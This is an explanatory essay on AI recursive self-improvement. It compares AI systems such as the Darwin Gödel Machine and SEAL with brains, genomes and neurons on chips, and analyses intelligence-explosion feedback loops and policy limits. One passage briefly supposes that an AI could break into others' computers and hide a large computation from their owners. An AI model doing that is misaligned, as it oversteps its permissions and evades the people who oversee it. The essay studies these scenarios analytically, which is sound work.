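| Darwin Gödel Machine | The first agent, the frozen models, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents | About two weeks of running models for one SWE-bench run | SWE-bench and Polyglot |
| Hyperagents | The first agent, the frozen models and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents | Model use and robot simulations | Conference decisions, robot performance, expert grades and Polyglot |
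| SEAL | The original weights, the passages or puzzles and the update method | About six hours on two H100s for each round of practice on facts | Questions and puzzles with known answers |
| Claude's training-code test | The starting code and the goal | Repeated runs of the code | Correctness checks and running time |
| Claude's work on its successors | Most of the goals, supervision and the final decisions | Running the agents, experiments and training | Software tests, benchmarks and people's own judgement |

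### Whether AI already reprograms itself

AI systems can now change their own memory and scaffolds. Agents routinely save notes that change what they do later, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite the code that runs them. Hyperagents can also rewrite their method of finding improvements. In all these experiments, though, most of the system's ability comes from a model that it cannot change.

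Whether a system that changes its own weights has reprogrammed itself depends on what counts as programming. SEAL chooses the data its model learns from, but code that people wrote calculates the new weights. Human engineers don't choose individual weights either. If an engineer reprograms a model by selecting data and starting a training run, then SEAL has reprogrammed itself, within the narrow limits its designers set.

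AI also writes much of the code that produces new AI systems, and in that sense it helps to reprogram its successors. It does not yet build them on its own. In June, Anthropic said of AI that designs and develops its own successor, "We are not there yet", and by the company's own estimate, people still led about three-quarters of its research and development in August. AI can also improve a chip's design, but it depends on a factory to make the chip.

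## What counts as programming a brain

Many versions of the intelligence-explosion argument rely on a contrast between AI systems, which could rewrite whatever produces their intelligence, and people, who have to work with the brains they were born with. But experience physically changes a brain throughout life, and present AI systems get most of their abilities from training, which looks more like education than like writing a program. So the contrast has to rest on something more specific than whether a system can change itself.

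### Improving knowledge and improving the brain

The best-known form of the contrast is in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which develops Yudkowsky's 2002 distinction between weak and strong improvement by sorting what goes into solving a problem into five levels:

1. The *object level* is the particular problem, such as building a bridge.
2. *Knowledge* is what the solver knows about the world, such as how gravity works.
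3. *Metaknowledge* is knowledge of how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
4. The *cognitive* level is the circuitry that does the thinking. People can't observe their own.
5. The *metacognitive* level is whatever built that circuitry. For people, this was natural selection. For an AI, it is the programmers.

In these terms, human culture improves the first three levels but not the fourth. As Yudkowsky puts it, "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. Its work at the object level has then changed its cognitive level.

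A common reply is that people already improve themselves through learning, writing and culture. Written numbers let schoolchildren do multiplications that almost nobody could do in their head, and a scientist with a library and a computer can solve problems that no unaided brain could. Yudkowsky compares recursion to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes each year's interest larger than the last, but human knowledge has compounded in a similar way for centuries.

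Compounding therefore doesn't distinguish AI from people. On Yudkowsky's account, the difference is that the human brain is fixed. A comparison with chimpanzees suggests how much the brain matters, since no amount of extra time would let a chimpanzee do a physicist's work. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, accepts both points and credits people with recursive self-improvement only "to a limited extent".

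Sotala lists the advantages that a mind running on a computer would have over a biological one. The main ones are speed, editing and copying:

- A mind that ran 10% faster than a person would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year.
- A digital mind could replace one of its algorithms with a better one, design new parts for particular tasks, or remove boredom and fatigue.
- Raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might need two or three decades before doing productive work. Copying a digital mind would take little time and would cost only the use of the hardware to run it.

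Amdahl's law limits how much adding processors can speed up a task. If a fraction f of the task can be split among n processors, the task runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f = 0.9, a thousand processors make it only about 9.9 times as fast, because the remaining tenth must still run in sequence.

Editing has a different limit because a mind must understand its own design well enough to know which changes make sense. Present AI systems are not easy to understand, and their weights are very hard to edit by hand, although Sotala expected that designers might build an AI to be easy to understand. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that editing a mind will remain difficult. He compares minds to cities, which work well mostly because people have got a great many details right. No theory of cities would let planners suddenly build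 one vastly better than New York, and Hanson thinks minds also have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them from scratch.

Hanson's argument is a stronger objection to a sudden leap than to self-improvement in general, because an AI could still make many small changes and test each one. But it does give some reason to doubt that an AI could read its own code and see what to fix.

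### Learning as physical change

Learning is the most obvious way people might program their brains. Its physical effects are clearest in simple animals. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when touched, and does so more strongly after a shock to its tail. Eric Kandel and colleagues traced the change to synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A single shock makes the sensory neurons release more of their chemical messenger for a while, and repeated training makes them grow new synapses, roughly doubling the number.

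Something similar seems to happen on a larger scale in people. A 2011 study by Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed 79 trainee London taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets. Those who qualified had gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for navigation, while those who failed had not.

When a conventional computer saves a street map, its memory cells change state, but its processor stays the same. In a brain, the synapses that store what someone has learned also carry out later thinking, so "acquiring knowledge" and "rewriting the brain" are partly the same process. Yudkowsky's distinction can still hold if the brain's *rules* for changing its synapses count as the circuitry. Studying French changes millions of synapses but probably leaves the student's learning rules much the same.

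Turing took a similar view in the 1948 report that distinguished screwdriver interference from paper interference (included in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He described people as machines subject to a great deal of interference. Twenty years of contact with other people turn an infant into a graduate, and teachers supply some of that interference deliberately. Turing accepted that reflexes such as sneezing have built-in circuits. But French and English speakers differ because of their training, not because they have developed separate French and English parts of the brain. The infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, could therefore be an "unorganised machine", largely random at first and later organised by training.

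Turing's simplest model of such a machine is a random network of units, each with a state of 0 or 1. Each unit takes input from two others. At each tick of a clock, it becomes 0 if both were 1 at the previous tick, and 1 otherwise. In a second version, every connection contains a small switch, and training consists of setting these switches. Each switch either passes on the opposite of the signal or blocks it by always sending a 1.

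Turing thought that a large enough network of the second type could become a universal machine. *Unorganized machines and the brain* reports that this design can't perform every logical operation because every connection has a switch. If both of a unit's switches reverse their signals, the unit outputs 1 whenever either original signal was 1. No combination of such units can turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Leaving some connections without switches solves the problem.

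Researchers still disagree about how much of the cortex is organised by training. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes a view close to Turing's, while Sotala cites a rival tradition, according to which evolution supplied specialised modules for recognising faces, detecting cheaters and learning language. Both sides agree that education changes the brain a great deal.

If software is broadly defined as whatever someone can change by supplying information, a teacher programs a pupil. But the teacher can't choose which synapses change, check the result except by asking questions, or restore the pupil to last week's condition. It is also hard to tell when a brain is programming itself. Turing called talk of a machine changing its own instructions "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one, and thought it useful only when people carefully separate the machine's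 normal operations from its self-modifying ones. In a computer, any operation that alters the stored instructions can be counted as self-modifying. A brain has no separate store of instructions, and almost anything it does may alter its synapses slightly.

### The genome as a program

The genome looks more like a stored program, since it is a long text in a four-letter alphabet that cells copy and read. In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr compared an animal acting on its genetic code to a computer following its program. That year, François Jacob and Jacques Monod wrote that the genome contains a "co-ordinated program of protein synthesis" as well as blueprints for individual proteins. They had worked out how the bacterium *E. coli* controls the genes it uses to digest lactose. A repressor protein normally sits on the DNA next to those genes and blocks them. When lactose is present, a molecule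 made from it causes the repressor to come off, and the cell starts making the enzymes it needs. This works much like the instruction "if there is lactose, make the enzymes".

The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller argued in *The Century of the Gene* (2000) that DNA does not control development the way a stored program controls a computer. A neuron and a liver cell from the same person have nearly the same DNA. They behave differently because they already contain different proteins, and those proteins determine which genes are active. Keller drew on a 1990 proposal by Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel that DNA may be more like data, with the rest of the cell acting as the program. Cloning supports the view that the rest of the cell matters. In 1996, researchers in Scotland put the nucleus of a sheep's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The udder cell's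 DNA then directed the growth of a whole lamb, Dolly.

One answer to Keller is that a computer program also does nothing without a processor. In 2010, a team led by Craig Venter synthesised the genome of one species of bacterium, about a million letters long, and put it into cells of a related species. The cells' descendants took on the characteristics of the first species, much as a computer behaves differently after loading a new program. Still, the team needed a closely related cell that could read the new genome. More importantly, a processor doesn't usually change as it runs a program, whereas the proteins a cell makes from its DNA alter how it reads the DNA next.

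Even if the genome is a program, it is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. An adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses among some 86 billion neurons, and it takes about 37 bits to specify one of those neurons. Naming just the target of every synapse would take 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome contains. This doesn't prove that genes leave the details unspecified, because a short program can produce a large and intricate pattern. But the difference in size fits Turing's suggestion that genes build a rough network for experience to organise.

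The genome therefore resembles an AI's training code more than its weights. Editing it in an adult would not undo the wiring that has already grown. Editing it in an embryo might produce a better brain, but that brain would belong to a successor, and the editor would have to wait about twenty years to find out how well it worked.

### Compiling a program into DNA

Engineers can nevertheless program living cells in the ordinary sense. Cello, a system that Alec Nielsen, Christopher Voigt and colleagues described in *Science* in 2016, translates Verilog, the language in which engineers design chips, into DNA. It works in five steps:

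1. An engineer describes in Verilog what a cell should do, such as glow only when one chemical is present and another is absent.
2. The software converts the description into a diagram of simple logic gates.
3. It assigns a repressor protein to each gate, choosing proteins so that each gate's output is strong enough to control the next.
4. It writes out a DNA sequence for the whole circuit.
5. A laboratory makes the DNA and puts it into *E. coli*.

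A typical gate has two inputs, either of which makes the cell produce a repressor. The repressor shuts off the gate's output, so the output is on only when both inputs are off. Wires keep the signals on a chip apart, but proteins drift freely around a cell. Each gate in a circuit therefore needs a different repressor, which limits the circuit's size.

The team built 60 circuits as Cello had designed them, without adjusting any afterwards. Forty-five worked correctly for every combination of inputs, and across all 60, 92% of the outputs were as predicted. This is impressive for a first attempt at automatic design, though a software compiler that got 8% of outputs wrong would be useless. The predictions were also specific to one strain of bacterium in particular conditions, so the design depended more on its material than a normal computer program does.

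Cello shows that a living thing can be programmed. But it controls only a few genes in a bacterium, and nobody can compile a skill such as speaking French into a pattern of synapses.

The nearest equivalent in a brain is much cruder. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT gave mice a false memory. As the mice explored a box, the neurons active in part of the hippocampus acquired a protein that made them respond to light. The researchers later put the mice in a different box and gave them mild shocks while using light to reactivate those neurons. Afterwards, the mice froze in fear in the first box, where they had never been shocked. The researchers had linked the first box to the shocks in the animals' brains, but they did it by reactivating a pattern the brain had already formed and relying on its normal way of learning.

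### Training neurons on a chip

The Australian company Cortical Labs trains living neurons connected to computers. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which neurons played a simplified version of the video game Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball.

The team grew a layer of neurons, some from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, on a chip covered in tiny electrodes. The ball's position determined which of eight electrodes stimulated the neurons and how fast it pulsed, from 4 to 40 times a second. The computer read the neurons' activity in other areas of the chip, moving the paddle up when some areas were more active and down when others were.

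Nothing obvious would make the neurons try to hit the ball, so the team used the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

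In the main experiment, the team compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15, over 399 sessions.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Chips with no cells, only the nutrient liquid | 80 | No |
| Neurons that received no information about the game | 42 | No |
| A computer program producing random noise | 38 | No |

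Human neurons did worse than the chips without cells in the first five minutes but better than all the controls later. Moving the paddle more does not fully explain the improvement, because the random program moved it most. The team varied the feedback in a further 486 sessions. Only neurons that received unpredictable stimulation after a miss improved over time. Those that received no stimulation after a miss did less well, and those whose game continued after a miss did worst.

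This is good evidence that feedback changed the neurons' behaviour within a session. But the neurons seemed to start learning from scratch in each new session, and the team did not find reliable improvement from day to day.

The paper's title caused a separate dispute over the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is a much weaker standard than having feelings. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, objected that such language was unsupported and oversold the work. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, defending the term as a technical one but accepting that they had left out some earlier research. A neuroscientist quoted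 by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the results interesting but unsurprising, and called them simple circuit responses. "Sentience" was a poor choice of word because most readers would take it to mean feeling, but the findings about how the neurons learned don't depend on it.

A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compared the cultures with standard AI learning algorithms. The neurons did better when the algorithms got only as much practice as the neurons could get in a real session. This comparison favours the neurons, because such algorithms usually start out knowing nothing and need a great deal of practice before they play Pong extremely well.

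Cortical Labs sells a machine called the CL1 for about $35,000, according to Top Gear's *Meanwhile, scientists have trained human brain cells in a petri dish* (2026). It can keep about 800,000 neurons alive for up to six months. In February 2026, the company released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. The neurons played badly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*.

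Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains that Sean Cole, an independent researcher, paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and that the combination did better than the algorithm alone. This suggests that the neurons contributed something, but it doesn't show how much they learned, because even untrained neurons might transform the signals in a way that helps the algorithm. Comparing trained and untrained neurons in the same system would be a useful test.

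The company advertises the CL1 as a computer that customers can send code to. That code controls the equipment around the neurons, not the connections between them.

| Part of the system | What sets it |
|---|---|
| The game and its rules | Code |
| How the game becomes electrical pulses | Code; in Doom, Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom* describes a mapping from the video to patterns of stimulation |
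| Which neural activity counts as which move | Code, with help from a learning algorithm in Doom |
| The signals that follow good and bad moves | Code |
| Connections between the neurons | Growth, then the neurons' response to the signals |

Programmers therefore write the code for the neurons' surroundings and train the neurons. SEAL and other systems that train neural networks have the same division, but their operators can save the weights after a good session and reload them the next day, which nobody can do with a dish of neurons.

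### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern neural networks, named this difference in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Digital chips of the same type all behave alike, so a network's weights can run on another chip if one breaks. In that sense, what the network has learned is immortal. Making chips so exact takes a lot of energy and expensive manufacturing, and Hinton proposed giving up this exactness for some purposes. In what he called *mortal computation*, a network could learn to use whatever cheap, irregular hardware it ran on, including properties that nobody had measured. Its weights would then be useless on any other device, and its knowledge would be lost when the device failed.

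Suppose two cheap devices each multiply an input by a weight, but imperfections make the first device's results 20% too high and the second's 10% too low. To multiply by 6, the first learns a weight of 5, since 5 × 1.2 = 6. If someone copies the 5 to the second device, it multiplies by only 4.5. One could correct a single weight after measuring both devices, but not billions of weights whose errors depend on each other. Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on unplanned effects within one chip, was an early example of this problem.

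Brains are mortal computers in Hinton's sense. No two have the same neurons in the same places, so one person's synapse strengths wouldn't work in another person's brain, and people have to pass on knowledge by teaching. AI researchers use a similar method called *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A network that correctly identifies a picture of a car may also give a small probability that it is a lorry and a far smaller one that it is a carrot. From these probabilities, the student network can learn that cars resemble lorries more than carrots. But distillation is slower than copying the network's weights, and the student usually acquires only some of the teacher's knowledge.

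A stronger claim is that brains have no separate algorithm that anyone could copy, even in principle. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued in a 2025 paper on consciousness that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate". They pointed out that neurons combine sudden electrical spikes with continuous chemical changes, that events at different scales affect each other, and that the need to save energy shapes how the brain computes. By contrast, a programmer can describe what a program does on a conventional computer without considering voltages or heat.

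All this makes it harder to find a short description of what a brain does, but it doesn't show that no description exists. If temperature affects a neuron's signals, a simulation can include the temperature. Algorithm and substrate may therefore be inseparable only in the sense that separating them takes a lot of computation. The more physical detail a simulation needs, the more computation it takes, and the less simulating a brain resembles copying a file.

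### Brain emulation

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that something is a mind because of what its parts do and how they affect each other, not what they are made of. They commonly argue for this with a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, since every remaining neuron would still receive the same signals. The engineers could then read the settings of all the devices and load them into a second set of devices.

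The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything about a neuron that matters, including how it changes during learning. Opponents can reject that assumption. Others accept it but doubt that the resulting system would be conscious. The intelligence-explosion argument depends only on the system's behaviour, because an unconscious copy of an engineer could still design things.

Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, would test the assumption in practice. So far, researchers have managed something much more limited in small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. For decades, though, nobody could reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show the strength of each connection. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the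 brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 100,000 neurons, using its wiring and the types of chemical messenger. The model correctly predicted which neurons would respond to certain tastes, even though it treated neurons as very simple devices. This is some evidence that much of the physical detail doesn't matter for some functions. But the model's connections were fixed, so it could not learn, and learning is the ability that matters most here.

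Sotala cites a 2008 estimate that emulating a human brain in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. An H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, using low-precision numbers. Even at that rate, an emulation would need between 250 and 2.5 billion chips. The upper figure is so large because an emulation may need detail below the level of whole neurons, and nobody knows how much.

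An emulated person could be sped up and copied immediately, but would not gain any understanding of how to improve the brain. Yudkowsky imagines chip engineers who are emulations running on the chips they design. Suppose they need 18 months of their own time to double the speed of chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third takes four and a half, and so on, with the total approaching 36 months. Yudkowsky calls this unrealistic, and physical limits would stop the doublings well before then. The scenario also assumes that the factories speed up along with the engineers. Still, it describes an explosion in which every step requires new hardware and nobody rewrites a mind.

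### Does copying carry the contrast by itself?

Trained neural networks fall between conventional programs and brains, because people teach them more than they write them, but they run on digital chips.

| | Neural network on digital chips | Living brain | Brain emulation, if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of most abilities | Training | Growth and learning | The learning of the original brain |
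| Exact copies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Move to another machine | Yes, if suitable | No | Yes, if suitable |
| Change in the rules of learning | Yes, by editing the training code | Very little, for example with drugs | Perhaps, by altering the simulated neurons |

Being able to copy and restore a system partly makes up for not understanding it. Suppose one in a hundred random changes to a mind makes it 1% better at its work, and the other 99 make it worse. An AI could try each change on a separate copy, keep a copy that improved, and delete the rest. After repeating this until it had kept 70 improvements, it would be about twice as good. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a version of this method. A person who could make the same changes to a brain but couldn't undo them would be unwise to try even one, because it would have a 99% chance of making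 the brain worse.

Copying also spreads an improvement. When a surgeon invents a better technique, other surgeons each have to learn it, but a company can load better weights onto all its suitable chips in minutes. Culture spreads some improvements among people, since a book can reach millions of readers. But culture passes on descriptions of skills much better than the skills themselves, and each new generation is born knowing almost nothing.

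Still, copying is not enough. Anyone can copy a pocket calculator's program, but making more copies won't improve it. An AI also needs a way to produce changes and a way to tell which ones help. It can change how it learns more easily than people can, because it can edit the code that trains its successors, while people can't edit the rules by which their synapses change. Its advantage in telling which changes help is much smaller, because it still has to train a network to judge a new training method, though this takes hours or months instead of decades.

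The contrast between AI and people therefore rests on exact copying and access to the learning procedure. Copying probably matters more at present, but it depends on the hardware that companies choose. If they moved to Hinton's mortal hardware to save energy, each device would have to be taught separately, and an AI that found an improvement would have to pass it on by teaching, much as people do.

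## What outside help each kind of improvement needs

Developers can copy an AI exactly, but each copy needs chips and electricity that someone has to supply. Yet general accounts of the intelligence explosion often say that an AI can rewrite its own code without outside help but needs people or factories to make any faster chips it designs. Some add that it could rewrite itself on a computer with no connection to the outside world.

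### The claim and its premises

The claim combines at least five premises:

1. An AI can edit its own code using only its files and the chips it already has.
2. It can find out by itself which edits are improvements.
3. The improved version can start work without anyone else having to act.
4. Faster hardware always requires people or factories to make something.
5. Those people and factories are outside the AI's control.

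On a strict reading, the first premise is false because chips need electricity and repairs. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or roughly one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Software restarted the run almost every time, and engineers had to do significant work only three times, but somebody still had to repair or replace the broken machines.

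Counting electricity as outside help makes the claim useless, though, because then nothing improves without help. A better test is whether each *further* improvement requires outsiders to do extra work. A power company does the same work whether the chips run the old program or the new one, but a new chip design requires a factory to make another set of chips.

By this test, the second premise holds for some improvements. An AI can run software experiments itself, although its chips limit how many it can run. Research on chips also needs physical experiments, which is one reason Forethought expects AI to have more trouble getting automatic feedback on hardware than on software.

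Whether an AI needs outside data depends on what it is trying to learn. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, with about 5,000 of Google's TPUs generating the games. It needed no human games because the rules determine who has won. An AI can also time a piece of code to see whether it has become faster, but it needs outside data to learn whether a new treatment helps patients. Forethought thinks AI companies can produce all the data needed to automate their own research, whereas specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge of chipmaking and pass it on from master to apprentice.

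The third premise depends on permission. An AI with access to its own scaffold can use an edit immediately, but a new training run needs thousands of chips, which the company allocates. A company racing its competitors might approve training runs in advance. An AI could also break into other people's computers, but it would have to hide a very large, energy-intensive computation from their owners.

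An AI with a budget can rent existing chips within minutes if a cloud company has some free, without anyone manufacturing new ones. The fourth premise is therefore wrong about *more* hardware, though it is right about *better* hardware, except for reconfigurable chips.

The fifth premise is true today, but robots could one day run the factories on an AI's instructions. The AI would then need less help from people, though it would still have to wait for the factories to make the chips.

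| Need | Editing the scaffold | Training new weights | Making a better chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Existing supply | Existing supply | The factory's supply, and more for any chips that add to the old ones |
| Experiments | Quick tests on existing chips | Many smaller training runs on existing chips | Simulations, then physical tests |
| Data | Results of the AI's own work | Self-made where something can check the answers, otherwise from outside | Design rules and measurements from the factory |
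| Permission | Access to the files | A large share of the company's chips | An order that the factory accepts |
| New production | None | None | A new set of chips |

A weaker form of the claim therefore still holds. Once a company has installed and powered its chips, an AI could in principle keep improving its software without any new outside help, whereas each improvement in chip design requires manufacturing new chips.

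### Chalmers's two explosions

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished two kinds of explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). In a *speed explosion*, faster processors let machine designers think faster and so build even faster processors sooner. In an *intelligence explosion*, each generation of machines is better at design than the last, even if it runs no faster. Chalmers pointed out that either could happen without the other, but they work particularly well together.

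His example combines gains in speed and intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every later machine can do the same. The first design takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Ten generations take just under four years and make the machines about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale the 10% is measured. Without the gains in speed, the same ten generations would take twenty years.

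Chalmers's distinction doesn't match the one between hardware and software, though people sometimes treat them as the same. A more efficient program can make an AI think faster on the same chips, and chips with more memory can hold a larger and more capable network. The outside help an AI needs to get faster depends on where the speed comes from. Every generation has to wait for a factory if each doubling of speed needs new processors, but not if the doubling comes from better code.

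### When the hardware is already there

An AI may also need little new outside help because the chip industry has already built the hardware it needs. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it.

Suppose running one such AI takes a billion dollars' worth of computers, and the price halves every two years. If somebody already has the right program, a billion dollars buys enough computers to run one copy, and the number grows only as computers get cheaper. If nobody finds the program for another twenty years, the same billion buys enough to run 1,024 copies on the day it appears. The owner could instead run fewer copies faster, as far as the program allows. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an intelligence explosion would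 be more likely, and the jump sharper, if software was the last thing needed. People would also get less warning, because computer prices have fallen fairly steadily whereas discoveries in software are hard to predict.

AI companies now buy chips about as fast as they can and put them to use, so there is no large idle stock waiting for better software. But training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training already owns enough chips to run a great many copies. This is how Chan and colleagues arrive at the equivalent of millions of researchers. The company would have to take those chips away from customers or other research, but it would not have to wait for more to be made.

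### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides the process into three loops by what AI improves. Its "chip technology" loop includes chip design as well as research on manufacturing equipment and processes. This table gives its rough estimates for each loop on its own.

| Loop | What AI improves | Who must cooperate | Main delay | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using a finished model | The AI company and whoever owns its chips | About three months to train a new leading model; much less for fine-tuning | About 50% |
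| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Also chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, by automating mining, construction and factory work | Also mining, building and power companies, and governments that grant permits | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

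The loops with the longest delays have the best chance of accelerating, since a loop can start slowly and still gain speed. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, at least until raw materials run short. Research may not scale this way, because new ideas may become harder to find. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

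Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own work. Chip research would follow, and physical production would come last because it needs advanced robots. Each feedback loop would keep running after the next one began. An intelligence explosion could therefore be driven by software alone, by software and chip technology, or by all three in a "full-stack" explosion.

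Software improvement might not produce an explosion alone but still contribute to a later one. Suppose AI programs become 1.6 times as efficient each time the total software research done by AI doubles, and the supply of AI research labour grows in proportion. Each doubling then requires twice as much research as the last, with only 1.6 times as much labour available, so progress continues but slows, with each doubling taking 25% longer than the one before.

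Now suppose that AI also works on chips, and that each doubling of chip research makes chips 1.4 times as fast. Like the software gain of 1.6, this would be too small to produce acceleration on its own. But the gains multiply, because better programs run on better chips, so each doubling of research in both areas multiplies the supply of AI labour by 1.6 × 1.4, or 2.24. Since the supply more than doubles each time, the doublings come faster and faster once the new chips have had time to arrive. More chips would also allow more software experiments, which might revive software progress if a shortage of experiments had held it back.

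Forethought estimates about a 75% chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together, and about a 90% chance that all three loops would. In one of its scenarios, software and chip research are both too weak to start an explosion, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. In another, a rapid software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and slower explosions involving chips follow.

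Software and chips also differ in how much they could improve. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits, and that better chips could add another factor of a million. The software estimate is very uncertain. It combines an assumption that training an AI as capable as the best human experts will at first take 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn with a guess that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain. Even if that guess is far too high, chips could keep improving after software has stopped.

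### Hanson and Yudkowsky on improving alone

In a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Robin Hanson objected to the idea of an AI improving without help. In a modern economy, many firms and people each make a small part of the improvements and get the rest by trading or copying. Hanson expected AI to develop the same way. One project might design a better memory system while another collected useful knowledge, and each would gain more from buying the other's work than from doing everything itself. No single system could then improve much faster than the economy around it.

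His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse and an early form of linked documents. If better tools for making tools were enough, Engelbart's group should have outgrown its competitors. It didn't, and other companies made most of the later improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough. The mouse helped with a small part of inventing the next tool, but the inventors' unchanged brains did most of it. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up a much larger part. He also doubted that AI projects could trade as easily as Hanson supposed, because a part built for one kind of mind may not work in another. The ancestors of humans did not swap brain improvements with the ancestors of chimpanzees, and humans ended up far ahead.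 Hanson thought this example supported his side, since people got ahead largely by sharing what they had learned.

So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies are close in ability, buy chips from the same few suppliers, and learn from published research. Yudkowsky thought a small project could pull far ahead. That looks much less likely now that training a leading model takes so many chips. But companies keep their weights and many of their methods secret, and the closer AI comes to doing all of a company's research, the more of the improvement process would happen inside that company.

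Progress could be fast even if Hanson is right about trade. He has suggested that after human-level machines arrive, the world economy might double every month or even faster. Thousands of traders could together produce an explosion that none of them could have produced alone. Hanson mainly objects to the idea that one system would leave the rest of the world behind.

### Limits on chips and limits on research

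Anyone whose help an intelligence explosion needs could refuse to give it, which gives governments a way to intervene. Forethought expects a software explosion to begin most likely in the United States and to give great power to whoever owns the chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve the countries that make chips or supply chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion might favour countries with a lot of industry and looser rules, such as China.

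The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. The restrictions limit hardware directly, but they can't stop programmers from finding better algorithms, and they give programmers a reason to look for them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had built with slower connections between chips to comply with the US rules. DeepSeek's engineers made up for some of the lost speed by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips.

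A ban on building more data centres would have a similar gap, because an AI could keep improving its software in existing ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. This would slow an intelligence explosion that needed more chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the size of training runs, which inspectors could check by tracking chips, and also prohibiting dangerous AI research. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit in a short document, which is harder to track than chips.

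A California bill, SB 27, would instead restrict what the largest developers do with the chips they have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research. They write that it would also make the company wait a set period after a model's weights last changed before using the model to automate that research. If training takes three months and the wait is one month, each round of the software loop takes four months instead of three. But the wait is counted from the last change to the weights, so a company could presumably keep improving a model's scaffold afterward without starting another wait.

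### Whether the rules cover AI-designed chips

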